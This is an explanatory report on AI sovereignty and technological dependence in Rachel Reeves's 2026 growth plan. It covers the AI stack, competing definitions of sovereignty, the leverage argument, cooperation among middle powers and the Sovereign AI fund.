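# AI sovereignty and technological dependence in Rachel Reeves's March 2026 growth plan

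## What Reeves said about AI and dependence on other countries

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to control the parts of artificial intelligence that matter most to it. In a lecture in London on 17 March 2026, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), said the state should use AI sovereignty to protect British interests. She also ruled out owning every layer of the technology, from the chips to the finished product. That leaves open which layers Britain should own and how exposed it would remain through those under foreign control.

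Reeves was giving the Mais lecture, an annual event at Bayes Business School where senior figures in British economic policy explain their thinking. Gordon Richardson, then governor of the Bank of England, gave the first one in February 1978, as Reeves (2024) recalled in *Rachel Reeves Mais Lecture 2024*. That lecture was the 36th in the series and her first. She gave it on 19 March 2024, when she was still shadow chancellor, the opposition's lead on the economy (Armstrong, 2024). She became chancellor after the election that July. According to the online magazine UnHerd, she is the first person to have given the lecture twice.

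### Securonomics and the conflict in Iran

Securonomics is Reeves's name for a growth policy in which an active state builds economic security and resilience. She launched it in May 2023 at the Peterson Institute, a think tank in Washington. According to UnHerd (2023), she argued there that supply chains designed above all to be cheap and fast fail in a crisis, as they did with protective equipment in the pandemic and with energy after Russia invaded Ukraine.

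By March 2026 she could point to another crisis, the conflict in Iran, which was threatening to push up British inflation. The government was working with other countries to keep oil and gas moving through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Gulf. Reeves (2026) said in *Mais Lecture 2026* that she had not planned to speak in such circumstances, but that they bore out her philosophy. She argued that under securonomics the state should choose which industries to pursue and which capabilities to protect, and take "an active interest in where things are made, and who makes them". She denied that this is protectionism, or just an insurance policy, where a country leaves its economy as it was and pays a higher premium against shocks.

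Reeves also made an economic case. She said Britain has had the sharpest slowdown in productivity growth of any G7 economy since the 2008 financial crisis, which she blamed mostly on low investment. She chose three areas to focus on over the next decade, which were regional growth, AI and innovation, and closer ties with the European Union. AI was meant to make the country richer, and British control over it was meant to make the country safer, but a policy can easily achieve one without the other.

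### The AI stack and what counts as dependence

A doctor who asks an AI system to summarise a patient's notes sees only an application. The application passes the notes to a model, a program that a developer has trained on data, and the model produces the summary. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity, and the hospital usually rents the use of all this from a cloud company. People who work on AI policy call the whole system, including the data, the AI stack, and they call its processing power compute. A handful of companies, most of them American, make the most capable models at any given time, which are known as frontier models.

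Buying any of this from abroad is ordinary trade, but it becomes dependence when a supplier or a foreign government could withdraw, limit or reprice something the buyer cannot quickly replace. Suppose the hospital's supplier doubles its price. This is only a nuisance if the hospital can switch to an equally good rival model within a week, but the hospital is dependent if it has built its records system around the first model. Having five suppliers does not help if a foreign government orders a cut-off and all five answer to that government. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, covers both problems in describing governments' growing dependence on a few firms and a few jurisdictions. It treats sovereignty as a range of strategies, well short of self-sufficiency, for keeping decisions in a country's own hands.

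Reeves cited a 17 per cent fall in gas imports between 2021 and 2025 as a measure of Britain's progress on energy, but gave no comparable figure for AI.

### Three responses to AI and a strategy in four parts

Reeves presented three options for AI in Britain. The country could let other countries, "whose values may differ from ours", shape and own the technology. It could leave AI to the market and let a very rich few decide the balance of risk and reward. Or it could chart its own path, with a state that "protects British interests through AI sovereignty". Hardly anyone argues for the first two options as she described them, so her framing leaves open the question worth debating, which is what the British path consists of.

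The emphasis also shifted between the publicity and the speech. The UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* included an extract released before Reeves spoke. In it, the last option was simply to "chart our own course", followed by a promise of the fastest adoption of AI in the G7. The extract did not include the phrase "AI sovereignty".

Reeves mentioned dependence in only one of the four parts of her strategy, the part on compute. She said Britain should build enough compute "to protect our interests and avoid excessive dependencies on others", but did not say how much is enough, when a dependence becomes excessive, or who the others are. The United States is home to most of the companies that matter here, but in her remarks on AI she mentioned it only as the one country whose start-up scene clearly outdoes Britain's. She counted the fact that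 every major AI lab is setting up or expanding in Britain as a strength, though a foreign lab's London office does not obviously make Britain less reliant on that lab.

The next part was to compete where Britain is already strong. Her examples were AI applications, AI chip design and cyber security. She never proposed that Britain build a frontier model. Most of the practical measures in her AI plan serve this aim: visas for skilled workers, limits on the non-compete clauses that stop staff from joining rivals, £5 billion for start-ups through the state-owned British Business Bank, and a new £500 million fund for AI companies. She also wanted government to be an early customer. She said public purchasing should be a launchpad for growing firms, "not a cheque for global incumbents", and officials would get guidance on when national security allows them to favour British bidders.

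Reeves turned next to the adoption of AI by firms and public services, which she expected to raise productivity. She ended with skills, which she called the most important part. The government hopes to train as many as ten million workers, and she announced an AI Economics Institute to track how AI affects productivity and jobs. Both parts aim to spread the benefits of AI within Britain, but they do little to change where the technology comes from, and fast adoption of foreign systems could make the country more reliant on them.

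Reeves described the policy of competing selectively by saying that Britain would not build "a sovereign wall to shelter behind", "but rather, a sovereign edge". Britain would lead in selected parts of the stack and buy the rest, instead of trying to keep the whole stack in British hands. Her admission about ownership came just before this, in a sentence that is garbled in the published text. She said the object "is that we can't own the whole stack". She may have meant that Britain is unable to own everything, or that owning everything cannot be the object of policy. Either way, Britain goes on buying parts of the stack from abroad, and the policy's success depends on whether the parts it leads in make that reliance safer.

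### Two claims about resilience

In this part of the lecture, Reeves used the word "resilience" twice within about a minute, for two different things that are easy to confuse.

Reeves said the government had concentrated on giving Britain enough data-centre capacity in order to protect sensitive data, support adoption at home and "ensure resilience from global shocks". She didn't explain how this would work, but the reasoning is probably that if British banks and hospitals run their AI on computers in another country, a damaged cable, a shortage or an order from that country's government can disrupt them. Using computers in Britain removes some of those risks but not all, because the chips, the operator and the model may still be foreign.

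Reeves also said that, as AI becomes fundamental to the economy, a thriving domestic AI sector is "a critical part of our own national resilience". She called this her "starting point" and reasoned from it without arguing for it.

Reeves's claims about computing capacity and about companies need separate evidence, because Britain could have either without the other. It could build many data centres that hold American chips and run American models, and still lack successful AI companies. British firms could also succeed in AI while renting all their computing from American clouds. Reeves said data centres are "not an end in themselves" and that finding the parts of the supply chain where Britain can win matters more. Her argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about companies, which she supported less.

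### From growing firms to a less dependent country

How would a larger British AI industry make Britain less dependent? Reeves did not lay the reasoning out as a sequence, but her remarks imply one:

1. With help from the state, British AI firms start and grow.
2. They stay in Britain as they grow.
3. Some of them come to supply something critical, which Britain would otherwise buy abroad or which other countries need.
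4. Other countries' need for it gives Britain leverage.
5. Britain depends less on others, or runs less risk in depending on them.

Reeves argued for the growth of British AI firms. She said the country's AI start-ups raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025, and more than half that amount in the first three months of 2026. She cited DeepMind, the self-driving company Wayve and the chip designer Arm as proof that Britain can produce such businesses, and listed measures to help the next ones.

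Reeves gave less support for her claim that these firms will stay in Britain. She offered talent, finance, friendly regulation and public contracts as reasons to stay, but in the lecture she mentioned no power to stop a firm from moving abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer. DeepMind, her first example, has belonged to Google since 2014.

It is largely an assumption that the surviving firms will supply something critical. A firm can grow very large by selling marketing software that nobody would miss in an emergency. Reeves said Britain should choose which areas to focus on by considering both its comparative advantage and where sovereign capabilities would give it "maximum leverage". She did not share the results, and the two tests can give different answers. A country following comparative advantage specialises in what it does relatively well and imports the rest. It may become excellent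 at AI applications while importing every model they run on, which is good for growth but leaves it as exposed to the makers of the models as before. If security were the priority, Britain would choose the layer that is hardest to replace, even if it is a mediocre producer of that layer.

Leverage is the boldest step, but Reeves did not explain what she meant by it. A PoliticsHome article on Britain's search for AI sovereignty gives two examples. Taiwan's dominance in chips gives the United States an interest in keeping the island independent of China. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the photolithography machines that print circuits onto chips. "They've got the Hormuz strait on AI technology", Dan Howl of BCS, the professional institute for IT, told PoliticsHome. These are extreme cases, but a British firm would need a product nearly as hard to do without, and the British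 government would need to be able and willing to withhold it. Reeves did not say which British product might qualify.

Even if all of this happens, the conclusion covers two outcomes that she did not separate. In the first, a British hospital buys a British system instead of an American one, which ends the dependence for that layer. In the second, Britain still relies on American models, but Americans also rely on something British, so a cut-off would hurt both sides. This leverage would not reduce Britain's dependence, though it might deter a government from exploiting it by singling Britain out. It would be little help against an accident, a supplier's bankruptcy, or a restriction that a foreign government imposes on everybody at once.

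The lecture makes a much stronger case for the policy as a plan for growth than as a plan for resilience. That doesn't make the policy a bad one. Growing firms bring jobs, tax revenue and expertise whether or not they improve security, and a country with its own AI engineers has more options in a crisis than one without them.

### The £2.5 billion

Alongside the lecture, the government announced what it called a record £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technology. Of this, £500 million is for the Sovereign AI fund, a state unit that invests in British AI companies and offers them compute and other support. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the fund on 16 April with her speech *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026). The remaining £2 billion is for quantum technology, mainly quantum computers, which use quantum physics to tackle certain problems that ordinary computers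 can't solve.

Most of the money was not new. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had recorded the £500 million as part of the June 2025 Spending Review. On the eve of the lecture, Schomberg (2026) reported for Reuters in *UK’s Reeves to pledge 1 billion pounds for quantum procurement* that £1 billion of the quantum money had already been announced. WiredGov's *UK Government announces up to £2 billion for quantum technologies* traces that sum to a December 2025 announcement by UKRI, the state's research funding body. The rest is a promise to spend up to £1 billion on buying quantum computers.

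| Part of the package | Amount | First announced |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI fund | £500 million | June 2025 |
| Quantum research, skills and facilities, over four years | More than £1 billion | December 2025 |
| Purchase of large quantum computers | Up to £1 billion | March 2026 |

The middle row includes more than £500 million for quantum computing and £125 million for quantum networks, according to the UK government's *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*. Another £205 million is for quantum sensors and navigation, which may one day let transport operate without satellites.

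The package's funding is oddly divided, given the strategy. Four-fifths goes to quantum technology, which the government hopes to deploy at scale by the early 2030s, while the AI systems that British firms and ministries use now run on conventional chips. Compute was the only part of the strategy that Reeves linked to dependence, yet the package has no separate allocation for data centres. The quantum funding may still prove a good investment in the next layer of technology to matter, since it is easier to gain a place in a market before anyone dominates it, but it does not reduce Britain's current reliance on other countries.

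### First reactions and a change of government

Business groups liked the lecture. techUK's *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais Lecture* (2026) welcomed the money and her statement that Britain could not turn inward. It asked for an energy policy that fits the government's ambitions for technology, and for a "pro-innovation" approach to AI and copyright. The CBI (2026), which speaks for large employers, backed the support for AI and quantum and the use of public purchasing to create early markets. But it complained that many firms lack the spare money to invest because energy and other business costs are so high.

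The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, was less enthusiastic. In its *Growth Mais-day*, Hale (2026) called the priorities sensible but found the goal of the fastest AI adoption in the G7 neither clear nor realistic. She also thought Reeves had said little new about raising private investment, the lack of which she blamed for slow growth. Her sharpest criticism was that an "active and strategic" state has to prioritise, yet the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy cover more than a third of the economy. UnHerd made the opposite complaint, that Britain is vulnerable partly because it has relied on too few sectors, especially the "knowledge economy". Both objections matter for the sovereign edge, which requires the government to pick a small number of positions and to be right about them. Neither business group asked whether successful British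 firms would make the country less dependent.

Reeves returned to the subject on 14 July, in her last major speech as Chancellor, to the City of London's financiers. In *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2026 speech*, Reeves (2026) promised "a serious plan on AI sovereignty", which she explained as backing British companies to win critical positions in the AI stack. She cited the Sovereign AI unit, the quantum purchases, a plan for AI hardware and the AI Economics Institute, but no longer included data centres.

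Six days later, on 20 July 2026, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister and made John Healey his Chancellor. Reeves and Kendall left the government (UK government, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). On 22 July the new government announced it would divide the work of Kendall's technology department among other ministries, with AI strategy going to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). Healey kept the aim of relying less on other countries, and in October he added £60 million to the Sovereign AI fund (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

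## What AI sovereignty means: control, not ownership

No country owns everything its AI runs on, but Alex Shandro, a partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, argued the day after Reeves's lecture that a country can control the critical parts. In comments that appear in Solicitors Journal's *AI adoption plans reflect global trends*, he called the term "AI sovereignty" a misnomer because the chain of suppliers behind an AI system is too complex for any nation or business to own from end to end. A country can still decide where to invest, what to build, whom to partner with, what to buy, and who manages and secures its data, intellectual property and compute.

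Reeves had already conceded that Britain can't own the whole AI stack, so she and Shandro agree about ownership. It is harder to say how much control Britain needs.

### How Nvidia popularised the term

Shandro credits the term's popularity to Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips power the leading AI systems. Huang told a Paris conference on 17 November 2023 that every country needs to build a sovereign AI that reflects its own language and culture, according to Scaleway's *The Best quotes from ai-PULSE 2023* (2023). The Stack's *NVIDIA sees a sovereign AI infrastructure race* quotes him telling financial analysts the same month that many countries were recognising the need for sovereign AI infrastructure. He went further at a summit in Dubai, saying that every country needs to own the production of its AI and cannot let other people do it, according to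 Zawya's *Create your own sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia's Jensen Huang tells WGS Dubai*. Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, a post on Nvidia's blog, gives the company's definition of sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks.

Huang's company stood to profit from his advice. In February 2024 he predicted that countries building AI at home would increase demand for Nvidia's products, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Nations Seeking Own AI Systems Will Raise Demand* (2024). The projects in France, Italy and Singapore that Lee described all involved Nvidia systems. Huang's cultural argument still has some merit, since a model trained mostly on English text may serve Italian speakers badly. But a country that follows his advice can build a model in its own language, host it at home, and still become dependent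 on one American chip company.

Shandro's definition also has a commercial background, as he wrote his fuller argument, A&O Shearman's *AI As A Strategic Asset* (2026), for company boards. It includes a rough scale of sovereignty. A fully sovereign system runs on local machines with no connection to outside infrastructure, which is unrealistic for all but the most critical uses. A low-sovereignty system runs in a public cloud on standard terms, with no guarantee of where the data is stored or which country's law applies. Options in between combine a global provider with local controls, such as a walled-off section of an American cloud.

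A company can get much of the control it needs from a well-drafted contract. A state has a harder problem, because the supplier's own government isn't bound by the contract and can order the supplier to stop. Britain could therefore satisfy most of Shandro's list by choosing all its suppliers freely, and still be unable to prevent them from being ordered to stop a year later. His definition works for a country only if control lasts beyond the purchase.

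### Strategies in the US, China, France and Singapore

In Shandro's comparison of national strategies, the United States is concentrating on frontier models and on being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks). It supports this by building infrastructure rapidly and by exporting. China lacks access to the leading chips, so it concentrates on using AI in industry and regulates heavily to achieve this. Britain has chosen to race to adopt AI, which he thought sensible for a country whose developers depend on foreign companies for compute.

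American policy fits this description fairly well. According to *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam initiative, the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan removes regulatory barriers, speeds up permits for data centres, offers allies "full-stack AI export packages" and uses export controls to keep advanced chips from adversaries. Shandro's summary leaves out how conditional the exports are. Even allies that pay for access can evidently lose it. By July 2026 the US had temporarily limited access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which alarmed Europeans, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026).

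China is building up its own chip industry to reduce its dependence on the US, as well as working on applications. Shandro's longer article makes this clear, though his short commentary could give the impression that Beijing has settled for applications. China has also added more power capacity since 2021 than the US has in its entire history, by the Chinese energy regulator's count. This is a problem for the idea that sovereignty is about control and that ownership hardly matters. Choosing a supplier gives a country control only while somebody is willing to sell. Once the US restricted sales of the best chips, China could get control over that layer only by making its own.

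France has gone further than Britain towards owning a model. Its government announced more than €100 billion for AI at a summit in Paris in 2025, and the country has its own model developer, Mistral. But Mistral plans to run its cloud platform on 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, according to TechInformed's *Will Nvidia's push create sovereign AI for Europe?*. A French hospital using a Mistral model would therefore still be exposed if the American government restricted chips, even though it would escape restrictions on American models.

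Shandro's list omits a kind of control that the European Union uses, the power to make rules. The EU has passed laws to bring chip production into Europe and to set conditions on other countries' access to European data. Foreign companies must meet its standards to sell in its market. This gives European governments influence over systems they neither own nor build, but product standards can't force a foreign government to let Europeans have the product.

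Singapore most closely matches Reeves's idea of leading in selected parts of the stack. It has backed a national AI programme with $500 million since 2017. One result is SEA-LION, a language model trained on local languages, which large foreign developers have less reason to serve well. Singapore has also signed digital trade agreements with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Chile. ai@cam concludes from this case that a small state does not need to be self-sufficient if it holds a useful position in wider networks.

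A&O Shearman sorts countries into superpowers, pioneers and specialists. Britain is a pioneer because it has some presence across the whole AI stack but still needs American or Chinese technology. Taiwan is a specialist because it dominates one part of the stack. As Liz Kendall later described it, the British government's plan is for Britain to gain the kind of power a specialist has.

### Three definitions that disagree

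Ministers were slow to define the term. After a March 2026 debate on technology sovereignty, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the government a series of questions. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, replied on 15 April. Under the heading "Defining sovereignty and Government position", he listed programmes, including the Sovereign AI fund, the AI Security Institute and competition policy, but gave no definition.

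Thirteen days later, Kendall (2026) defined AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities" in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (a defence think tank in London). The purpose was to gain more control and leverage over the issues that matter most. To have leverage, she argued, Britain must become a "keystone" of the world's technology, a partner others can't do without. She wanted to do this by backing more British AI companies and working more closely with other middle powers (countries such as France, Germany and Canada that have influence but lack the scale of the US or China). She also promised that the government would keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment.

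The Cambridge definition is older and more demanding. In November 2025 ai@cam defined AI sovereignty as a country's ability to build, control and govern AI in line with its own priorities. Participants at its July 2025 workshop said Britain was weak in several areas critical to sovereignty, including compute, foundation models (large general-purpose models), chip manufacturing and energy. ai@cam concluded that current policy would "not yet" let Britain influence the AI systems shaping its future.

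All three definitions reject self-sufficiency, and in a speech they would sound much alike. They come apart when applied to particular cases.

| Case | Shandro: control | Kendall: fewer over-dependencies, more leverage | Cambridge: develop, control and govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry rents an American model, keeps its own data and can switch to a rival in a week | Sovereign | Acceptable, but Britain gains no leverage | Falls short, because Britain has developed nothing |
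| A British firm makes a part that every AI data centre needs, while the NHS runs on American models | The NHS has no more control than before | A success for leverage | Mixed: strong in hardware, weak in models |
| The NHS uses a British model that is worse than its rivals and has no buyers abroad | Sovereign, if the NHS was free to choose | Less dependence, but no leverage | Sovereign |
| A British regulator can order changes to any AI system sold to hospitals | Not on his list | Relevant, since she wants a say in standards | Counts as governing |

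The firm that makes the essential part is the most important case for British policy, because it is what Reeves and Kendall hoped to produce. Such a firm counts as a success by Kendall's definition, even though it makes no hospital safer unless the leverage works. Like Reeves, Kendall combined reducing dependence with gaining leverage, but a government can make progress on one while the other gets worse.

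The Cambridge definition has the opposite weakness. A country can meet it with a second-rate national model that doctors would rather not use, leaving patients worse off. Shandro's definition is the most practical of the three if one adds that control must survive a dispute with the supplier or its government. A country can then check whether it meets the definition by listing the parts of a real system and identifying who could withdraw each one.

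### A hospital's AI system, layer by layer

Suppose a British firm sells a hospital the tool from the previous section that summarises a patient's notes. The firm built the tool on an American model, which runs in a data centre in Britain on chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese factory made. The times below are rough estimates and would vary from hospital to hospital.

| Layer | Who could withdraw it | How soon the hospital would feel it | Time to replace it |
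|---|---|---|---|
| The British firm's tool | The firm, if it fails, changes owner or ends the contract | Weeks or months, usually with some notice | Months, for purchasing, safety checks and training |
| The American model | Its developer, or the US government | Minutes | Days to connect another model, then weeks or months to test it |
| The data centre in Britain | Its operator, and the US government if the operator is American | Hours to weeks | Weeks or months, if there is spare capacity elsewhere |
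| The chips | The US government through export controls, or a war or accident that stops production in Taiwan | Months or years, because installed chips keep working | Years |

Chips are the layer that would take longest to replace, but another layer could disappear faster. If Taiwan's factories stopped tomorrow, the hospital would notice nothing for some time, because the chips in its data centre would keep working. It would be affected later, when those chips wore out or it wanted more capacity. Britain designs chips but lacks the factories to make them, as ai@cam points out, so it could do little to get new ones sooner.

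The model poses a different sort of risk because the hospital never receives it. The hospital sends text to a system that the developer controls, and the developer can refuse to answer. ai@cam compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when having a vaccine manufacturer, AstraZeneca, at home helped Britain while other countries restricted exports. Physical supplies usually take time to run out, whereas a provider can cut off an AI service remotely and immediately. The provider can also change the service without warning, which may be harder to spot. After an update, for example, a summary might leave out allergies that it used to include.

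Switching models is often technically easy, because models take in and return text in much the same way, but checking that the new one is safe to use on patients' notes is slow. If a US order covered every American developer, the hospital would have to find a model from a developer in another country.

As a fairly cheap precaution, the British firm could keep an open-weight model in Britain, test it every few months and switch to it in an emergency. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model and run it on their own machines. It might write poorer summaries than the best American model, but nobody could switch it off from abroad. The hospital would then be much less dependent at the model layer, even if Britain owned no frontier model.

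Although the data centre is in Britain, an American operator would still answer to American law. According to the trade magazine Computer Weekly, the British cloud provider Civio told the House of Lords that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities request data held anywhere in the world from providers under US jurisdiction. Civio said those providers need not tell their customers. Narayan was more reassuring in his letter to Onwurah, writing that the government had assessed American law, including this act, when it approved certain transfers of personal data to the US. Who can read patients' notes is a separate question from who can stop the service, but it belongs under Shandro's heading of who secures the data.

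The hospital's purchase would count as a success for Reeves's growth plan, because a British AI firm has won a public customer. The system is partially sovereign at best on A&O Shearman's scale. Kendall's verdict would depend on whether she counted the American model as an over-dependence, and she never said when dependence becomes over-dependence.

### The leverage argument

If Britain can't remove a dependence, it might still make others reluctant to exploit it. The government put this most strongly in *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the press release for Kendall's speech. Britain would concentrate on a few things it does better than anyone, "so crucial that we can never be cut out". But a supplier that others can't do without may still lose access to what it buys.

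Suppose a British company makes the best component for moving data between AI chips, and American data centres rely on it. The US government is considering an order that would cut Britain off from a frontier model. For the threat of withholding the component to deter that order, British ministers would need the legal power to stop exports, the company would have to be unable to avoid the ban by producing abroad, and American buyers would have to be unable to find a substitute before the shortage hurt them. Most of all, the US government would have to believe that Britain would stop the exports.

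It is hard to see why Washington would believe that. An export ban would deprive a British company, perhaps one the state had paid to build up, of its best customers, and its other customers would see that British supplies carry political risk. The US could respond with further restrictions, and it has many more available because it hosts the frontier models and most of the compute. Kendall herself said that nothing in her plan should weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the US. That is sensible for a British minister to say, but it also gives Washington reason to think Britain is unlikely to retaliate. Britain would also feel the effects sooner, because the hospital would lose its model within minutes, while American data centres could run for months on the components they had already installed.

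Being indispensable can deter the United States from cutting Britain off, even without a British threat to retaliate, if the cut-off would itself harm American interests. For example, if the British company uses the American model to design its components, losing the model would delay deliveries to American data centres, which would give Washington a selfish reason to maintain access. But Washington could exempt that one company and leave the hospital cut off, so this protects the supplier more reliably than it protects the country.

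The AI Security Institute is a state body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Kendall called it one of Britain's world-leading strengths and said it had tested and verified Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model could discover new cyber vulnerabilities. The US has asked AI labs to hold back new models from the institute, according to *Locked in*, published by the London think tank IPPR in November 2026. The institute's expertise ought to make Britain hard to leave out, but its reputation did not prevent this request, and it can't test models without access to them.

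IPPR concluded that, even with ambitious reform, Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint like Taiwan's in chips on its own. The keystone strategy is therefore possible but unlikely to succeed, which makes it a poor reason to delay cheaper protections such as a tested backup model.

### Pooling with middle powers and the EU

IPPR would prefer Britain to manage its dependence on American frontier models together with other middle powers, which could become indispensable as a group. The second half of Kendall's plan also called for such cooperation, with joint investment in parts of the AI industry where the partners share an advantage, and joint work on AI security. Her model was the Quantum Development Group, a 13-country forum for cooperation on quantum technology, including investment. She also listed agreements with France, Germany, Canada and Japan. The only funding she specified for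 any of them was £6 million for a quantum project with Germany, a tiny amount compared with what the superpowers spend.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) sets out four approaches for a middle power. It can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. British policy in 2026 contained a good deal of the first three. Reeves's sovereign edge is specialisation, the Tech Prosperity Deal with the US is alignment, and Kendall's partnerships are sharing. Ministers discussed hedging least, although it would help the hospital most in the short run by giving it a second model, from a different country, to use if the first one stopped.

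Chatham House, the foreign-affairs institute that published that paper, made more specific suggestions in a July 2026 article. The article argues that Britain should have enough computing capacity at home to run the AI models that essential services rely on, rather than try to outbuild the US or China. Any surplus should go to British start-ups, universities and a technology stack shared among middle powers. NATO allies could agree common standards for cloud services, to pool their demand and avoid being tied to a single vendor. The article cites gov.uk, the British government's website, whose code other governments have copied and adapted. The precedent is encouraging but modest, because software costs far less to share than a chip factory.

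Countries could also exercise power jointly by setting standards. Turobov (2025), writing for Cambridge's Bennett School, wanted Britain to lead a coalition of middle powers in developing AI standards. He also wanted a rising share of public AI contracts reserved for domestic firms. Common standards would make it easier for the hospital to switch suppliers, provided the suppliers adopt them.

The EU could offer Britain a larger market, Mistral's models and, through the Dutch firm ASML, a chokepoint in chipmaking. But Britain gave up its vote on EU rules when it left, so following them would replace some American influence with European influence. The Dutch government would also decide whether to withhold ASML's machines, and the Dutch economy would suffer if the US retaliated. The Netherlands might accept that risk if the US had cut off the whole of Europe, but probably not if only Britain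 had lost a model, even one its hospitals used.

Pooling resources between countries is more convincing as a way to create alternatives than as a way to threaten retaliation. A group of countries could pay for an open-weight model that their hospitals and ministries test in advance and keep ready as a backup, which would be useful without any of them having to retaliate. Pooling would do little about dependence on chips, at least for many years, because the partners mostly buy from the same American designer and Taiwanese factories.

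### Choosing which dependencies to accept

Forrester, a technology research company, assumes that a country like Britain will remain dependent. According to Computer Weekly's *Reeves speaks up about UK sovereign AI*, it considers national frontier models often unrealistic and unnecessary, and advises mid-sized nations to decide which countries to depend on for AI, how much and on what terms. Dario Maisto, a Forrester analyst, doubts that a country of Britain's size could build its own cloud and AI capabilities, because the hyperscalers (the few very large, mostly American cloud companies) have had years to refine theirs. He gave the example of macros, the small programs that automate work in Microsoft's Excel spreadsheets, and thinks the only real alternative comes from Google. A British office that switched from Microsoft to Google would still have an American supplier, so it would be no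 better protected against an American order.

The advice is sound but limited. It forces a government to rank its dependencies, which governments tend to put off when they talk about sovereignty. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological chokepoints* offers some help with this. If a country is highly exposed in an important technology but can do little about it, the paper recommends accepting the dependence, reducing lock-in and ring-fencing the most sensitive uses. If the country has practical tools, the paper recommends intervening at selected points, for instance through public purchasing, standards and work with allies. If exposure is high but the technology matters little, it recommends leaving things alone. In the hospital's case, the chips belong in the first group. The model probably belongs in the second, because the hospital could arrange a backup.

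Britain had published no such ranking when Reeves left office. In July 2026 the House of Commons science and technology committee called for an overarching plan for technology sovereignty, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. The previous Conservative government had sorted critical technologies by whether Britain should own them, collaborate on them or just have access to them. The committee found that Labour had not mentioned this framework in any of its publications, and that Britain had no list of countries it would cooperate with. Starmer argued that publishing a list of technologies in need of investment would show hostile states where Britain was vulnerable. This is a fair objection to a public list, but it doesn't apply to keeping a private list or publishing the criteria.

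The government's own science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, called for the same kind of ranking in a July letter to Narayan (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*). The council said the government needed a clear view of "where national capability matters, where dependence is acceptable", and where Britain could credibly lead. It recommended mapping the country's AI infrastructure and making one official responsible for coordinating investment decisions. It also wanted public services, including healthcare, to try out British models while keeping access to the leading foreign ones.

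The hardest part of Forrester's advice is setting the terms. Britain could ask suppliers for notice before they withdraw a model, or for help moving to a rival, and either would be valuable to a hospital. But its agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia are non-binding memoranda, and ai@cam warns that Britain has few ways to enforce them if a partner fails to deliver. An order from Washington would override even a binding contract, so the most important terms would have to come from the US government.

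## The Sovereign AI fund: state investment in British companies

Britain has little say over the terms on which it buys American AI, so Reeves's plan relies on British companies to supply more of what the country needs, or something Americans need. The Sovereign AI fund is the state's most direct way of helping them. It buys small shareholdings in AI companies and offers them supercomputer time, visas and a route to government contracts. By the start of December 2026 it had bought shares in at least eight.

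Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords on 1 June that the fund would reduce strategic dependence and give Britain a stake in an economy that AI is changing. The minister said it would not replace foreign cloud providers or make Britain self-sufficient. A shareholding can give Britain a stake without reducing its dependence. If the state owns part of a drug company that triples in value, the Treasury gains, but a hospital that uses an American AI model still relies on it.

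### Who chooses the companies

The fund buys shares through British Technology Investments Ltd, a company the government already owned, as Narayan (2026) explained in *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer to Parliament. An independent investment committee, authorised by the company's board, makes the vast majority of decisions. The company's board may decide exceptional cases itself, and a separate strategy board oversees the whole programme. The fund began in Kendall's technology department, but the Cabinet Office has announced the investments since that department lost its AI work in July.

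Venture capitalists run the fund. James Wise, the chair, is a partner at Balderton Capital, and Joséphine Kant, who leads its investments, came from Google and the American start-up programme Y Combinator, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026). The managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, is also an investor, and a daughter-in-law of the former prime minister Tony Blair. Narayan (2026), asked in Parliament about political connections, replied that the managing partner was selected through a three-month, five-stage competition.

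Independence makes it harder for ministers to steer money towards friends or marginal constituencies, but it also leaves the choice to people whose main test is commercial. Wise said investments must have the potential to be "a huge commercial success", as Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) reported. He has also written that the taxpayer should earn a reward for taking the risk, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government’s £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026). A spokesman for the fund told EMEA Finance that it also considers strategic relevance and technical merit.

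These tests can conflict. A company that keeps a tested backup model ready for the NHS would be valuable in an emergency. But it might earn modest fees the rest of the time and never become a huge success, so the fund's commercial test could rule it out.

### Money, computers and visas

A typical investment is between £1 million and £10 million, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. The fund does not disclose individual sums. Boardwave (2026), a network for technology founders and executives, puts the upper limit at £20 million, though the limit on the fund's website is £10 million.

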